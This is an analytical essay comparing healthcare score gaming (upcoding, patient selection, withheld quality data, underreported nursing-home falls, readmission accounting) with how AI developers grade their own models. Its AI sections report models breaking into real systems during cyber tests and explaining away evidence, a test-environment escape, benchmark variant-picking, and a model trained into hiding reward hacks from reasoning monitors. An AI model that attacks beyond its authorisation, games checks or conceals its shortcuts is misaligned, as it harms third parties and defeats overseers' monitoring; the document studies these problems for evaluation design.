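|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Old | MedPAC and the CMS officials | 10% |
| 2022, hypothetical | New | The CMS officials | 1.5–2% |
| 2026, projected | New | MedPAC | about 4% |

The officials also assumed that plans would code exactly as before. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, expect plans to adapt, so they think the officials probably overstated how much the new model helps. MedPAC adds a yearly increase to its figures. A summary that MedPAC (2026) presented in June supports an estimate between the two. In that summary, scores for 2024 were about 9 per cent too high under the new model, compared with 18 per cent under the old one. The cut would reduce the 9 per cent excess to between 2 and 3 per cent.

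MedPAC's figure is uncertain too. A year earlier it had projected an excess of 16 per cent for 2025, before the cut, and it now says 12. Its method also counts any real difference in health as a difference in coding, and at least one study that used medical records and laboratory results found more diabetes among private-plan members. However, MedPAC has found that plans record uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare does and diabetes with complications far more often, which looks more like relabelling than a real difference in health. A study that used prescriptions to adjust for health still found risk scores growing about 1 per cent a year faster in private plans. The overpayment is real, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on the difference between 3 per cent and 5.

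### Fraud, aggressive coding and complete records

None of these estimates measures fraud. Imagine a woman with diabetes whose blood tests show moderate kidney disease. Her doctor in traditional Medicare treats both but records only the diabetes, because the visit pays the same either way. If she joins a private plan and its reviewers add the kidney disease, her record becomes more complete. If the plan sends a nurse to her home to run a quick screening test, then reports poor circulation in her legs that no doctor goes on to confirm or treat, the coding is aggressive but may still be legal. If the plan reports a stroke she never had, it has committed fraud.

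Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, notes that some writers use "upcoding" only for fraud, while others include any coding that would be lower if payment did not depend on it. CMS permits plans to record additional genuine conditions and pays them more for some combinations, such as diabetes with heart failure. MedPAC says that fuller documentation and fraudulent data both contribute to the gap, and that the available data are often not enough to tell them apart. In a letter to CMS, Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that works on health costs, cites a finding that about half of the gap comes from searches of old records and from health risk assessments, which are surveys of a member's conditions, often done at home. These activities can uncover neglected illness, but they can also produce diagnoses that lead to no care.

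Complete and truthful records can still cause overpayment. CMS bases each condition's weight on spending in traditional Medicare, where doctors are more likely to record a condition such as kidney disease when it is serious enough to need attention. The weight therefore reflects the cost of treating fairly sick patients, but a plan that finds every mild case collects the same amount for each. Audits for accuracy can't remove this part of the overpayment because the charts contain nothing false.

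With pneumonia codes, risk scores and expected deaths, the measured party supplies an input to its own score. This causes problems when the input requires judgement and is hard for outsiders to check. It need not do much harm when the input is hard to reclassify, as with the number of patient deaths a hospital reports.

### AI developers grade some of their own work

AI developers supply several inputs of this kind. Their incentive is mostly the opposite of a health plan's, because they usually gain from recording a danger as less severe than it is.

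In AI, the closest counterpart to a hospital's expected deaths is the baseline against which a developer measures a change. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It said it had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. Nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI, so the company has to estimate that pace itself. If it overestimates how fast its staff would work unaided, the speed-up looks smaller, just as upcoding makes a hospital's death rate look lower by raising its expected deaths.

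Developers also judge how dangerous their own models are. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. The risk itself may well have been very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised one of its ratings in a later report to reflect uncertainty, although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower one. The equivalent in health care would be a health plan deleting diagnoses it could have defended.

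The most detailed case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), which disclosed that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

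Anthropic classified the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (the harness is the software that runs the test), mainly because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they reached was part of the simulation. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. It compared its incidents favourably with one at OpenAI, whose models had exploited an unknown flaw to break out of a closed test environment.

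In September, Anthropic withdrew most of that interpretation. It had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the task history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have stopped them. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

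Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It came across the transcripts while assembling material for METR to review. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

The facts of the three original incidents had changed little between the two posts. In July, Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the systems were simulated. The category did change, and as with pneumonia, the party with the most at stake chose it. Anthropic had also relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs when it categorized the incidents, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. An automated monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness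 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason, since the model's reasoning expressed the belief that the systems were simulated.

There is no evidence that the July label was a deliberate misclassification. Anthropic blames its haste to disclose, and it published the damaging revision itself. However, it already expected METR to examine the same transcripts, which makes the revision weaker evidence of candour. Outsiders still have little to check the labels against. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, but a member of Congress complained on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he requested or said how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year (Casar, 2026).

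Honest readers can also disagree about the same evidence. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how, in October, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both analysed a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the incident, newer models began the attack in at most 13 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that test recognition explained the improvement, but the institute thought the evidence left that possibility open.

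The condition that made upcoding possible is present in AI, and at least one developer's first label was too lenient, but no one has yet done a study that could show intent. Dafny's design suggests how to do one. Little now depends formally on whether a developer calls an incident operational or a failure of alignment. If a certifier begins to suspend models only for alignment failures, researchers could have outsiders classify incidents from before and after that date without seeing the developers' labels. If the share labeled operational then jumped in the developers' labels but not in the outsiders', the difference would be hard to explain except as intentional mislabeling.

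## How did providers select easy cases, and can AI developers do the same?

A hospital can select its patients, taking easy or profitable cases and avoiding hard ones, which economists call cream-skimming. Unlike upcoding, which changes how patients look on paper, cream-skimming leaves every record truthful, so an auditor who compares bills with charts finds nothing wrong. Health plans and doctors have also selected after the results were in, by choosing which ones to show.

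### Heart surgeons and their report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for risk, but surgeons still had reasons to turn away very sick patients. A surgeon can see that one patient's diabetes is far worse than another's, even when the state's data record only that both have it. A few unlucky deaths could also damage a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals would improve it.

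*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) looked for signs that providers were selecting easy cases in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. It compared bypass patients with all patients admitted with a heart attack. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can choose their patients, but a heart attack is an emergency and hospitals mostly treat whoever arrives. If only the bypass group became healthier, selection was the likely cause. The study then compared the trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

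Bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, judged by their hospital spending or days in hospital during the previous year, but heart attack patients did not. The chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent, but all the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before, and they had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the blocked artery with a balloon.

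The sicker patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5 percent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points if we assume the New York report cards took effect in 1993, but did not change significantly if we assume 1991. One benefit was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. But hospital spending rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

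According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly patients fell significantly faster in New York than nationally, while patients kept their access to surgery. Dranove and colleagues objected that favourable studies like this one had not considered everyone who might have needed surgery. Such studies can miss a rise in deaths among all the people who need an operation, because deaths may still fall among those who have one.

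The two findings are compatible because the number of operations can hold steady, or even grow, while surgeons shift towards healthier patients. Peterson and colleagues' data also end in 1992, the year New York began to name surgeons. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that because of report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

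Angioplasty report cards came later and seem to have had a similar effect. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared heart attack patients in three states that published results with patients in seven nearby states that did not. Among those in cardiogenic shock (when the heart can't pump enough blood) or cardiac arrest, 41.5 per cent had an angioplasty in the reporting states and 46.7 per cent in the others. Overall mortality among heart attack patients did not differ.

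Massachusetts started reporting during the study, so its rates can be compared before and after. The share of its shock and arrest patients who had an angioplasty barely changed, from 44.2 to 43.9 per cent, while the share in non-reporting states rose from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent. So Massachusetts cardiologists didn't cut back on treating these patients, but they may have held back from treating more. Or their rate may have had less room to rise because it started higher.

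The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) suggests some kinder explanations. Some patients may have had bypass surgery instead, and cardiologists may have withheld angioplasty where it was futile. The unchanged mortality fits that reading. Good judgement is hard to distinguish from self-protection here because the data look the same whether a doctor declines a hopeless case or a risky one. New York later excluded some of the sickest patients from its ratings.

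*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), associates public reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes and with the avoidance of high-risk cases. I trust the evidence that providers shifted towards healthier patients more than any estimate of how many deaths that shift caused.

### Selection that nobody intends

Medicare Advantage plans gain more from who joins them than from how they code diagnoses. MedPAC projects that favourable selection will raise payments to plans by about 11 per cent in 2026. Medicare is projected to pay $76 billion more than the same people would cost in the traditional programme, and selection accounts for $57 billion of that.

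Plans can end up with members who cost less than predicted without trying to. Suppose two people of the same age have the same recorded illnesses, and the formula predicts that each will cost $1,000 a month. One sees several specialists and costs $1,200, while the other avoids doctors and costs $800. A private plan offers dental care but limits its members to certain doctors. The first person stays in traditional Medicare to keep the specialists. The second joins the plan, which collects $1,000 a month for someone who would have cost Medicare $800. Plans can encourage this through the benefits they offer, but MedPAC's estimate covers the whole difference, whatever the cause.

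### Choosing which results to show

A simpler option for health plans was to stop publishing their scores. In the late 1990s, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private body that accredits health plans, collected scores on measures such as childhood immunisation, but plans could refuse to let it publish them. McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed the plans that had agreed to publication. Of 329 plans that published scores in 1997, 161 (49 per cent) withdrew the next year. Of 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23 per cent) withdrew in 1999. In 1998, the odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for plans scoring in the bottom third as for those in the top third. In 1999, they were 5.7 times as high.

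The cost of collecting data can't explain most of these withdrawals, because just over half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to NCQA privately. Until shortly before the study appeared, plans that withdrew also remained eligible for accreditation. Critics quoted in HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) said the data were old, but their age doesn't change what they show about voluntary disclosure. The law required plans with Medicare members to disclose.

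Withdrawal also distorts the average. If three plans score 60, 70 and 80, the published average is 70. If the lowest-scoring plan withdraws and the other two each drop 2 points, the published average rises to 73.

The US government later let doctors choose quality measures that affect their pay. Under the standard version of the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which began in 2017, a doctor usually reports six measures from a list of roughly 200. If the doctor submits more than six, CMS counts the ones with the best scores. Two doctors with the same total score may have no measure in common, and either may do poorly on all the measures they left out. In 2018, MedPAC called for abolishing the scheme, partly because doctors' scores were not comparable.

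### What selection alone adds to a score

Picking the best result raises a score even if there is no real difference to find. Suppose a developer has N equally good variants of a model, and each one's test score equals its true level plus an independent, normally distributed error. The expected error of the highest score, in standard deviations, is

N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability that an error falls below x. For two variants this gives 0.56, for ten 1.54, for 27 about 2.0 and for a hundred 2.51. The first few extra attempts therefore bring most of the gain.

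Real data fit the formula well. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets for testing prediction models, measured how much scores are inflated when researchers train the same model from several random starting points and report only the best result. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Reporting the best of ten attempts inflated it by 0.016 on average, and the best of a hundred by 0.026. The ratio between the two, 1.63, is exactly what the formula predicts. The inflation shrank with the square root of the number of test cases and was nearly zero at 5,000.

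Many safety tests are much smaller than that, and a pass mark makes the problem worse. If a certifier required 85 per cent on a random draw of 200 dangerous requests, a model that handles 80 per cent of such requests correctly would pass a single attempt about 4 per cent of the time. If its developer could try ten times with new draws and submit the best result, the model would pass about one time in three.

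### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64 per cent of the time.

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it launched its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many variants and release the best one without disclosing the others.

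To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They began the study after Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than they expected.

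Arena replied that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. This is poor reassurance, because a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from that random error. If the margins, about 21 points either way, were the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by chance.

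Arena's simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This implies a smaller error for each variant, which would be expected if each collected more votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but inconsistent figures. Ten variants add about 100 points in one passage, while 20 add about 50 in another. Arena objected that the original chart depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Meta's actual gain is unknown because nobody outside has the private scores.

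The two sides also disagree about what counts as bias. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that variants often differ in real quality and that finding the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose. I think that is right when the company then sells the winning variant and voters like it for reasons that matter to its users. Llama 4 did not clearly meet either condition. Meta had entered an "experimental" version customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said afterwards that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

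Private testing also gives companies data, because each variant collects requests from Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to live voting.

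Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. Arena's first promise covered only companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now also keeps a public list of the models it retires from voting. If a company wants a launch score for a model that isn't yet generally available, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

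But companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and the failures remain secret. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Scoring the winner on fresh votes removes the part of its gain that came from luck, because those votes played no part in choosing it. The public still can't learn from those votes how many variants a company tried, or whether it tuned them to voters' tastes.

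### Missing benchmarks, missing questions and refusals

A developer also chooses which benchmarks to report in a launch announcement. It may unintentionally favour its strengths, much as health plans attract members who cost less to insure. Engineers watch certain benchmarks while building a model, keep working until those scores rise, and then report them.

Outsiders often have no second result to compare with the published one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected published results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and found that 98.2 per cent of the pairings had results from only one party. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to reproduce it, while outsiders supplied about 17 per cent of them. Without these settings, disagreements are hard to settle. *GardenBench* (2026) mentions that Google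 reported an MMLU score of 71.8 per cent for a Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.2. The gap could come from selection or from a difference in how they asked the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, lists selective testing and disclosure among current problems.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers some evidence that the benchmarks leading developers report do not overstate their models' ability. It put models and benchmarks on a common scale, then estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and once from the rest. The first estimate should be higher if developers tuned their models to the reported benchmarks or published only flattering ones. The difference was not statistically significant. However, the study counted a benchmark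 as reported if any leading developer had ever published a result on it, so it could not detect a company that hid its own bad score on a benchmark its rivals used.

Developers can also leave out individual questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, after omitting 23 that would not run on its systems. It disclosed the omission and said that counting those tasks as failures would give 52.1 per cent. Health plans could also leave out cases, with less disclosure. McCormick and colleagues describe how a plan calculating its mammography rate first looked for a record of each woman's scan. If it found none, it could search for a reason to exclude her, such as an earlier double mastectomy. Each exclusion might be medically correct, but the plan looked for exclusions only among women with no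 recorded scan.

Finally, a model can decline to answer hard questions, which raises its score if the evaluator counts only attempted questions. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right, but declines 25 hard ones, of which it would have got only five right. Its score rises from 70 to 87 per cent. As with the cardiologists, the refusals may be good judgement, because a model that declines questions it would probably get wrong is more useful than one that guesses. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of questions attempted next to the share answered correctly.

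On a test for dangerous knowledge, a model that refuses to answer looks less capable and therefore safer. But if it can explain how to culture a virus, someone who gets around its safeguards can still obtain the answer. Evaluators need to measure the model's knowledge on a version without refusals and test the safeguards on the released version.

### What a mandatory, complete test would remove

Suppose that a certifier chooses the benchmarks, runs every item on the exact model that the developer will sell, and publishes the result whether or not the model passes. Such a test would also prevent the developer from releasing a model before the certifier has access to it. It would remove some forms of selection, but others would need separate measures.

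| Form of selection | Would a mandatory, complete test remove it? |
|---|---|
| Reporting only favourable benchmarks | Yes |
| Withdrawing after a low score | Yes |
| Dropping test items | Yes, if the score counts missing items as failures |
| Declining hard questions | Only if the scoring rule accounts for refusals |
| Submitting the best of many variants | Only the lucky part, and only with a retest on fresh tasks |
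| Turning away risky users | No |

Hassabis's plan would begin with a voluntary review, and the health plans' record suggests that developers expecting the worst results would be the most likely to stay away. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory audits would prevent the developers it covers from opting out.

Turning away risky users is the closest AI counterpart to what the heart surgeons did. Fixed benchmarks prevent this because every model gets the same tasks, while surgeons get different patients. The problem would return if a certifier also judged models by how often they cause harm in real use. A developer could then lower its incident rate by closing security researchers' accounts, or by having its model end any conversation about suicide, even where the model would have helped. To detect this, the certifier would need to follow everyone who came for help, including the people the developer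 turned away, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients.

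## When did scores improve only on paper?

A provider can also improve its score by changing its records, without choosing different patients or treating them differently. Peter Pronovost, who led patient safety work at Johns Hopkins Medicine, described one such documentation-only improvement at his own hospital in 2015.

Medicare had just cut payments by 1 per cent to 721 hospitals for their rates of preventable harm, such as serious blood clots, bedsores and accidental cuts. In Maryland, up to 9 per cent of a hospital's revenue depended on quality measures, while the average hospital's margin was under 3 per cent. Pronovost's hospital assigned several full-time employees to work on its scores, and its doctors, nurses and administrators also spent time on them. Its measured harms fell by 40 per cent, but well over 80 per cent of that improvement came from documentation and coding rather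 than better care, Pronovost wrote in the Armstrong Institute's *Health Care Shouldn't Judge Itself by Flawed Tests*.

This is close to the split in the invented clinic, where documentation produced 80 per cent of the rise in the score. But the clinic's extra documentation was worthless, while the hospital's may have made the measure more accurate. Medicare counted harms from billing data, and for some measures more than half of those harms proved false when staff checked the clinical notes. For example, if nobody recorded that a patient arrived with a pressure ulcer, the hospital would seem to have caused it. Recording the ulcer on arrival corrects the error but does not make patients any safer, so a regulator would be wrong to treat the 40 per cent fall as progress, even though nobody had lied.

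A hospital can also appear safer by not checking for harm. Pronovost cites research showing that published rates of blood clots depended mainly on how aggressively hospitals screened for them. AI developers' incident counts have the same weakness. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR, and it would have ranked better in a league table of reported incidents if it had not searched.

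### Falls that nursing homes left out

A nursing home resident who breaks a hip in a fall usually goes to hospital, and the hospital sends Medicare a bill with codes for the injury and its cause. The home must also report any fall with major injury in a discharge assessment, which CMS uses to calculate the home's star rating. The two documents describe the same fall, and the hospital has no stake in the home's rating.

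The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked whether nursing homes had reported the serious falls that appeared in hospital bills for July 2022 to June 2023. Staff matched each bill to a discharge assessment dated within a day of the hospital admission. The homes had left out 18,369 of 42,236 falls, or 43 per cent, according to *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025).

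For-profit homes omitted 45 per cent of falls, non-profit homes 39 per cent and government-owned homes 33 per cent. The gap between rural homes (31 per cent) and the rest (48 per cent) was wider, and the states ranged from 21 per cent in South Dakota to 61 per cent in California, with Washington, DC, at 64. Five-star homes omitted 45 per cent and one-star homes 43 per cent, so families could not use star ratings to identify homes that underreported. One large five-star home in New York had 13 of these falls and reported three. Its published fall rate was 1.3 per cent, against a national average of 3.4.

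Homes with the lowest published fall rates omitted almost two-thirds of the falls, while those with the highest omitted about a third. HHS OIG concluded that low published rates probably reflect missing reports. That pattern alone is weak evidence of deliberate omission. Any omission lowers the published rate, so some of the pattern would appear even if homes forgot falls at random.

*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) provides a better check. It covers 98,669 serious falls among long-stay residents between 2011 and 2017, of which nursing homes reported 60 per cent. In an earlier national study led by Sanghavi and published in 2020, homes reported 58 per cent of major falls. In the 2023 study, homes that reported fewer than half of their falls had an average published fall rate of 2.6 per cent, compared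 with 3.7 per cent for homes that reported at least 80 per cent. Yet hospital bills showed almost the same rate of serious falls in the two groups, 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents. The homes that reported least also had higher quality ratings (3.69 stars against 3.52) but lower ratings from state inspectors (2.69 against 2.84).

Neither study established why homes left falls out, and some of the evidence points away from deliberate concealment. HHS OIG found that homes omitted 54 per cent of falls among short-stay residents but 27 per cent among long-stay residents, although only the long-stay fall rate counts towards the stars. A home that was gaming its rating would hide long-stay falls first. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that agencies that care for patients at home omitted 55 per cent of falls in the year to June 2021, when CMS had not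 yet published any agency's fall rate and the rate affected neither stars nor payment. Sanghavi and Chen also found that states whose homes reported more falls tended to report fewer pressure ulcers, which is hard to explain if homes are simply either honest or dishonest.

Much of the under-reporting is therefore probably due to carelessness, or to nurses not finding out how badly a resident was hurt after the ambulance left. The incentive still matters because it affects which mistakes people correct. Pronovost's hospital assigned full-time staff to correct records of harms that it had entered by mistake. A nursing home that leaves out a fall gets a better rating, so it has little reason to look for the omission. Honest errors in both directions can then produce a flattering score. An AI developer will bias its score in the same way if it rechecks the test items its model failed and removes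 those with faulty answer keys, but doesn't check the items the model passed just as carefully.

### Did fewer patients return to hospital?

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals when more of their patients than expected return within 30 days. The penalties first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010, and early studies attributed the fall to it. Later researchers traced much of the fall to two changes in how hospitals recorded patients.

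The first change was to the claim form, where CMS raised the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could submit from 9 to 24 in January 2011, according to *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*. Listing more diagnoses raises the number of patients expected to be readmitted, just as extra codes raise a hospital's expected deaths, so the adjusted readmission rate falls even if just as many patients return. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* cites one estimate in which allowing for this removes 48 per cent of the decline. Other studies put the share at half to two-thirds, according to Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*. This could happen without any hospital exaggerating, because CMS had made room for the extra codes.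 But hospitals also had new financial reasons to record severity at the time, and were installing electronic records that made it easier.

The second change was the growth of observation stays. A patient under observation may be in the same ward, with the same doctors and nurses, as an admitted patient. But the hospital bills the observation patient as an outpatient, and the readmission measure does not count the stay. Suppose 100 heart failure patients go home and 22 return within a month. If the hospital admits 19 of those 22 and keeps the other three under observation, its readmission rate is 19 per cent. The measure also entirely excludes patients whose first stay was under observation.

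Sabbatini and colleagues recalculated the rates from nearly nine million hospital stays between 2009 and 2015. They used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim to remove the effect of the longer form. They then compared the three penalised conditions with others.

| Change in 30-day readmissions, in percentage points | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting admissions only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
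| Counting observation stays too | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 (not significant) |

Observation stays therefore account for more than half of the fall that remained after the coding correction. Nearly all of that share comes from patients who were placed under observation when they returned. When Sabbatini and colleagues counted those returns but excluded patients whose first stay was under observation, the fall was 0.72 points, close to the final figure.

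Hospitals had reasons for using observation that were unrelated to readmission penalties. Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short admissions, and a later rule advised against admitting most patients who would stay for fewer than two midnights. An earlier study found that hospitals whose readmissions fell more had not increased observation after discharge any more than other hospitals. So the evidence for deliberate gaming is weak, but the published rate was still misleading.

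Readmissions did fall slightly, by about two-thirds of a percentage point for the penalised conditions. The penalties probably explain little of the drop, because readmissions fell at least as much for conditions that carried no penalty. That comparison alone could hide a real effect, since a hospital that improves discharge planning for heart patients may improve it for everyone. But readmissions fell even more at hospitals exempt from the programme, and heart failure readmissions fell about as much in Canada, which had no such penalties. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* also found no larger improvement at hospitals where Medicare patients filled more of the beds, although these hospitals had more at stake.

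### Diagnoses that remove a patient from the measure

A diagnosis can remove a patient from the calculation as well as adjust the expected result. CMS rates nursing homes on the share of residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, because homes have used them to sedate people with dementia. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom these drugs are a standard treatment.

Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, so its rate is 20 per cent. A doctor then records schizophrenia for eight of the 20. The measure excludes residents with that diagnosis, so the home now has 12 residents on the drugs out of 92, and its rate falls to 13 per cent even though nobody has stopped taking them. The new rate is correct if the diagnoses are true, but if they are false, eight people have a serious psychiatric illness wrongly on their records and the measure no longer covers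 residents it was supposed to protect. HHS OIG reports that its earlier work found nursing homes both under-reporting antipsychotic use and wrongly excluding residents from this measure.

Classifying patients out of a measure does more damage than ordinary upcoding, which keeps them in it. The AI counterpart would be a rule that lets a developer exclude a failed safety test by calling it a fault in the test software, or a real incident by calling it a simulation. Some failures belong in those categories. A certifier would need to decide which ones without relying on the developer's label, and publish how many it excluded.

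### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

AI already has a well-measured case in which only the documentation improved, and it happened by accident. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this text for signs of cheating. One common form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model passes the automatic check on a task without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a programming model might write code that detects the test and returns the expected answer.

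According to Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Training therefore rewarded the model for not writing about shortcuts, whether or not it took them. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

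- The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent.
- Features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent refers to words, and the last pair of figures gives a proportion of the shortcuts, so neither gives a number of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 per cent rise means it took 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10 per cent, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An evaluator who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while cheating became more common and harder to detect.

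The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model kept writing about hacks at roughly the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped writing about them in the first run.

As in the invented clinic, part of the reward's effect was on documentation, but here nobody decided to mislead. Training strengthened whatever avoided the penalty. This kind of documentation may be especially easy for some models to produce. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores very high on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet. If a certifier made clean reasoning a condition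 of sale, developers would have a reason to train for it directly, and the reasoning would become less useful as evidence.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Some benchmark gains reflect real changes in a model but have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether higher scores on safety benchmarks reflected anything besides greater capability. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

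They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which results vary most, to give each model a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking, with 100 per cent for identical rankings and zero for unrelated ones.

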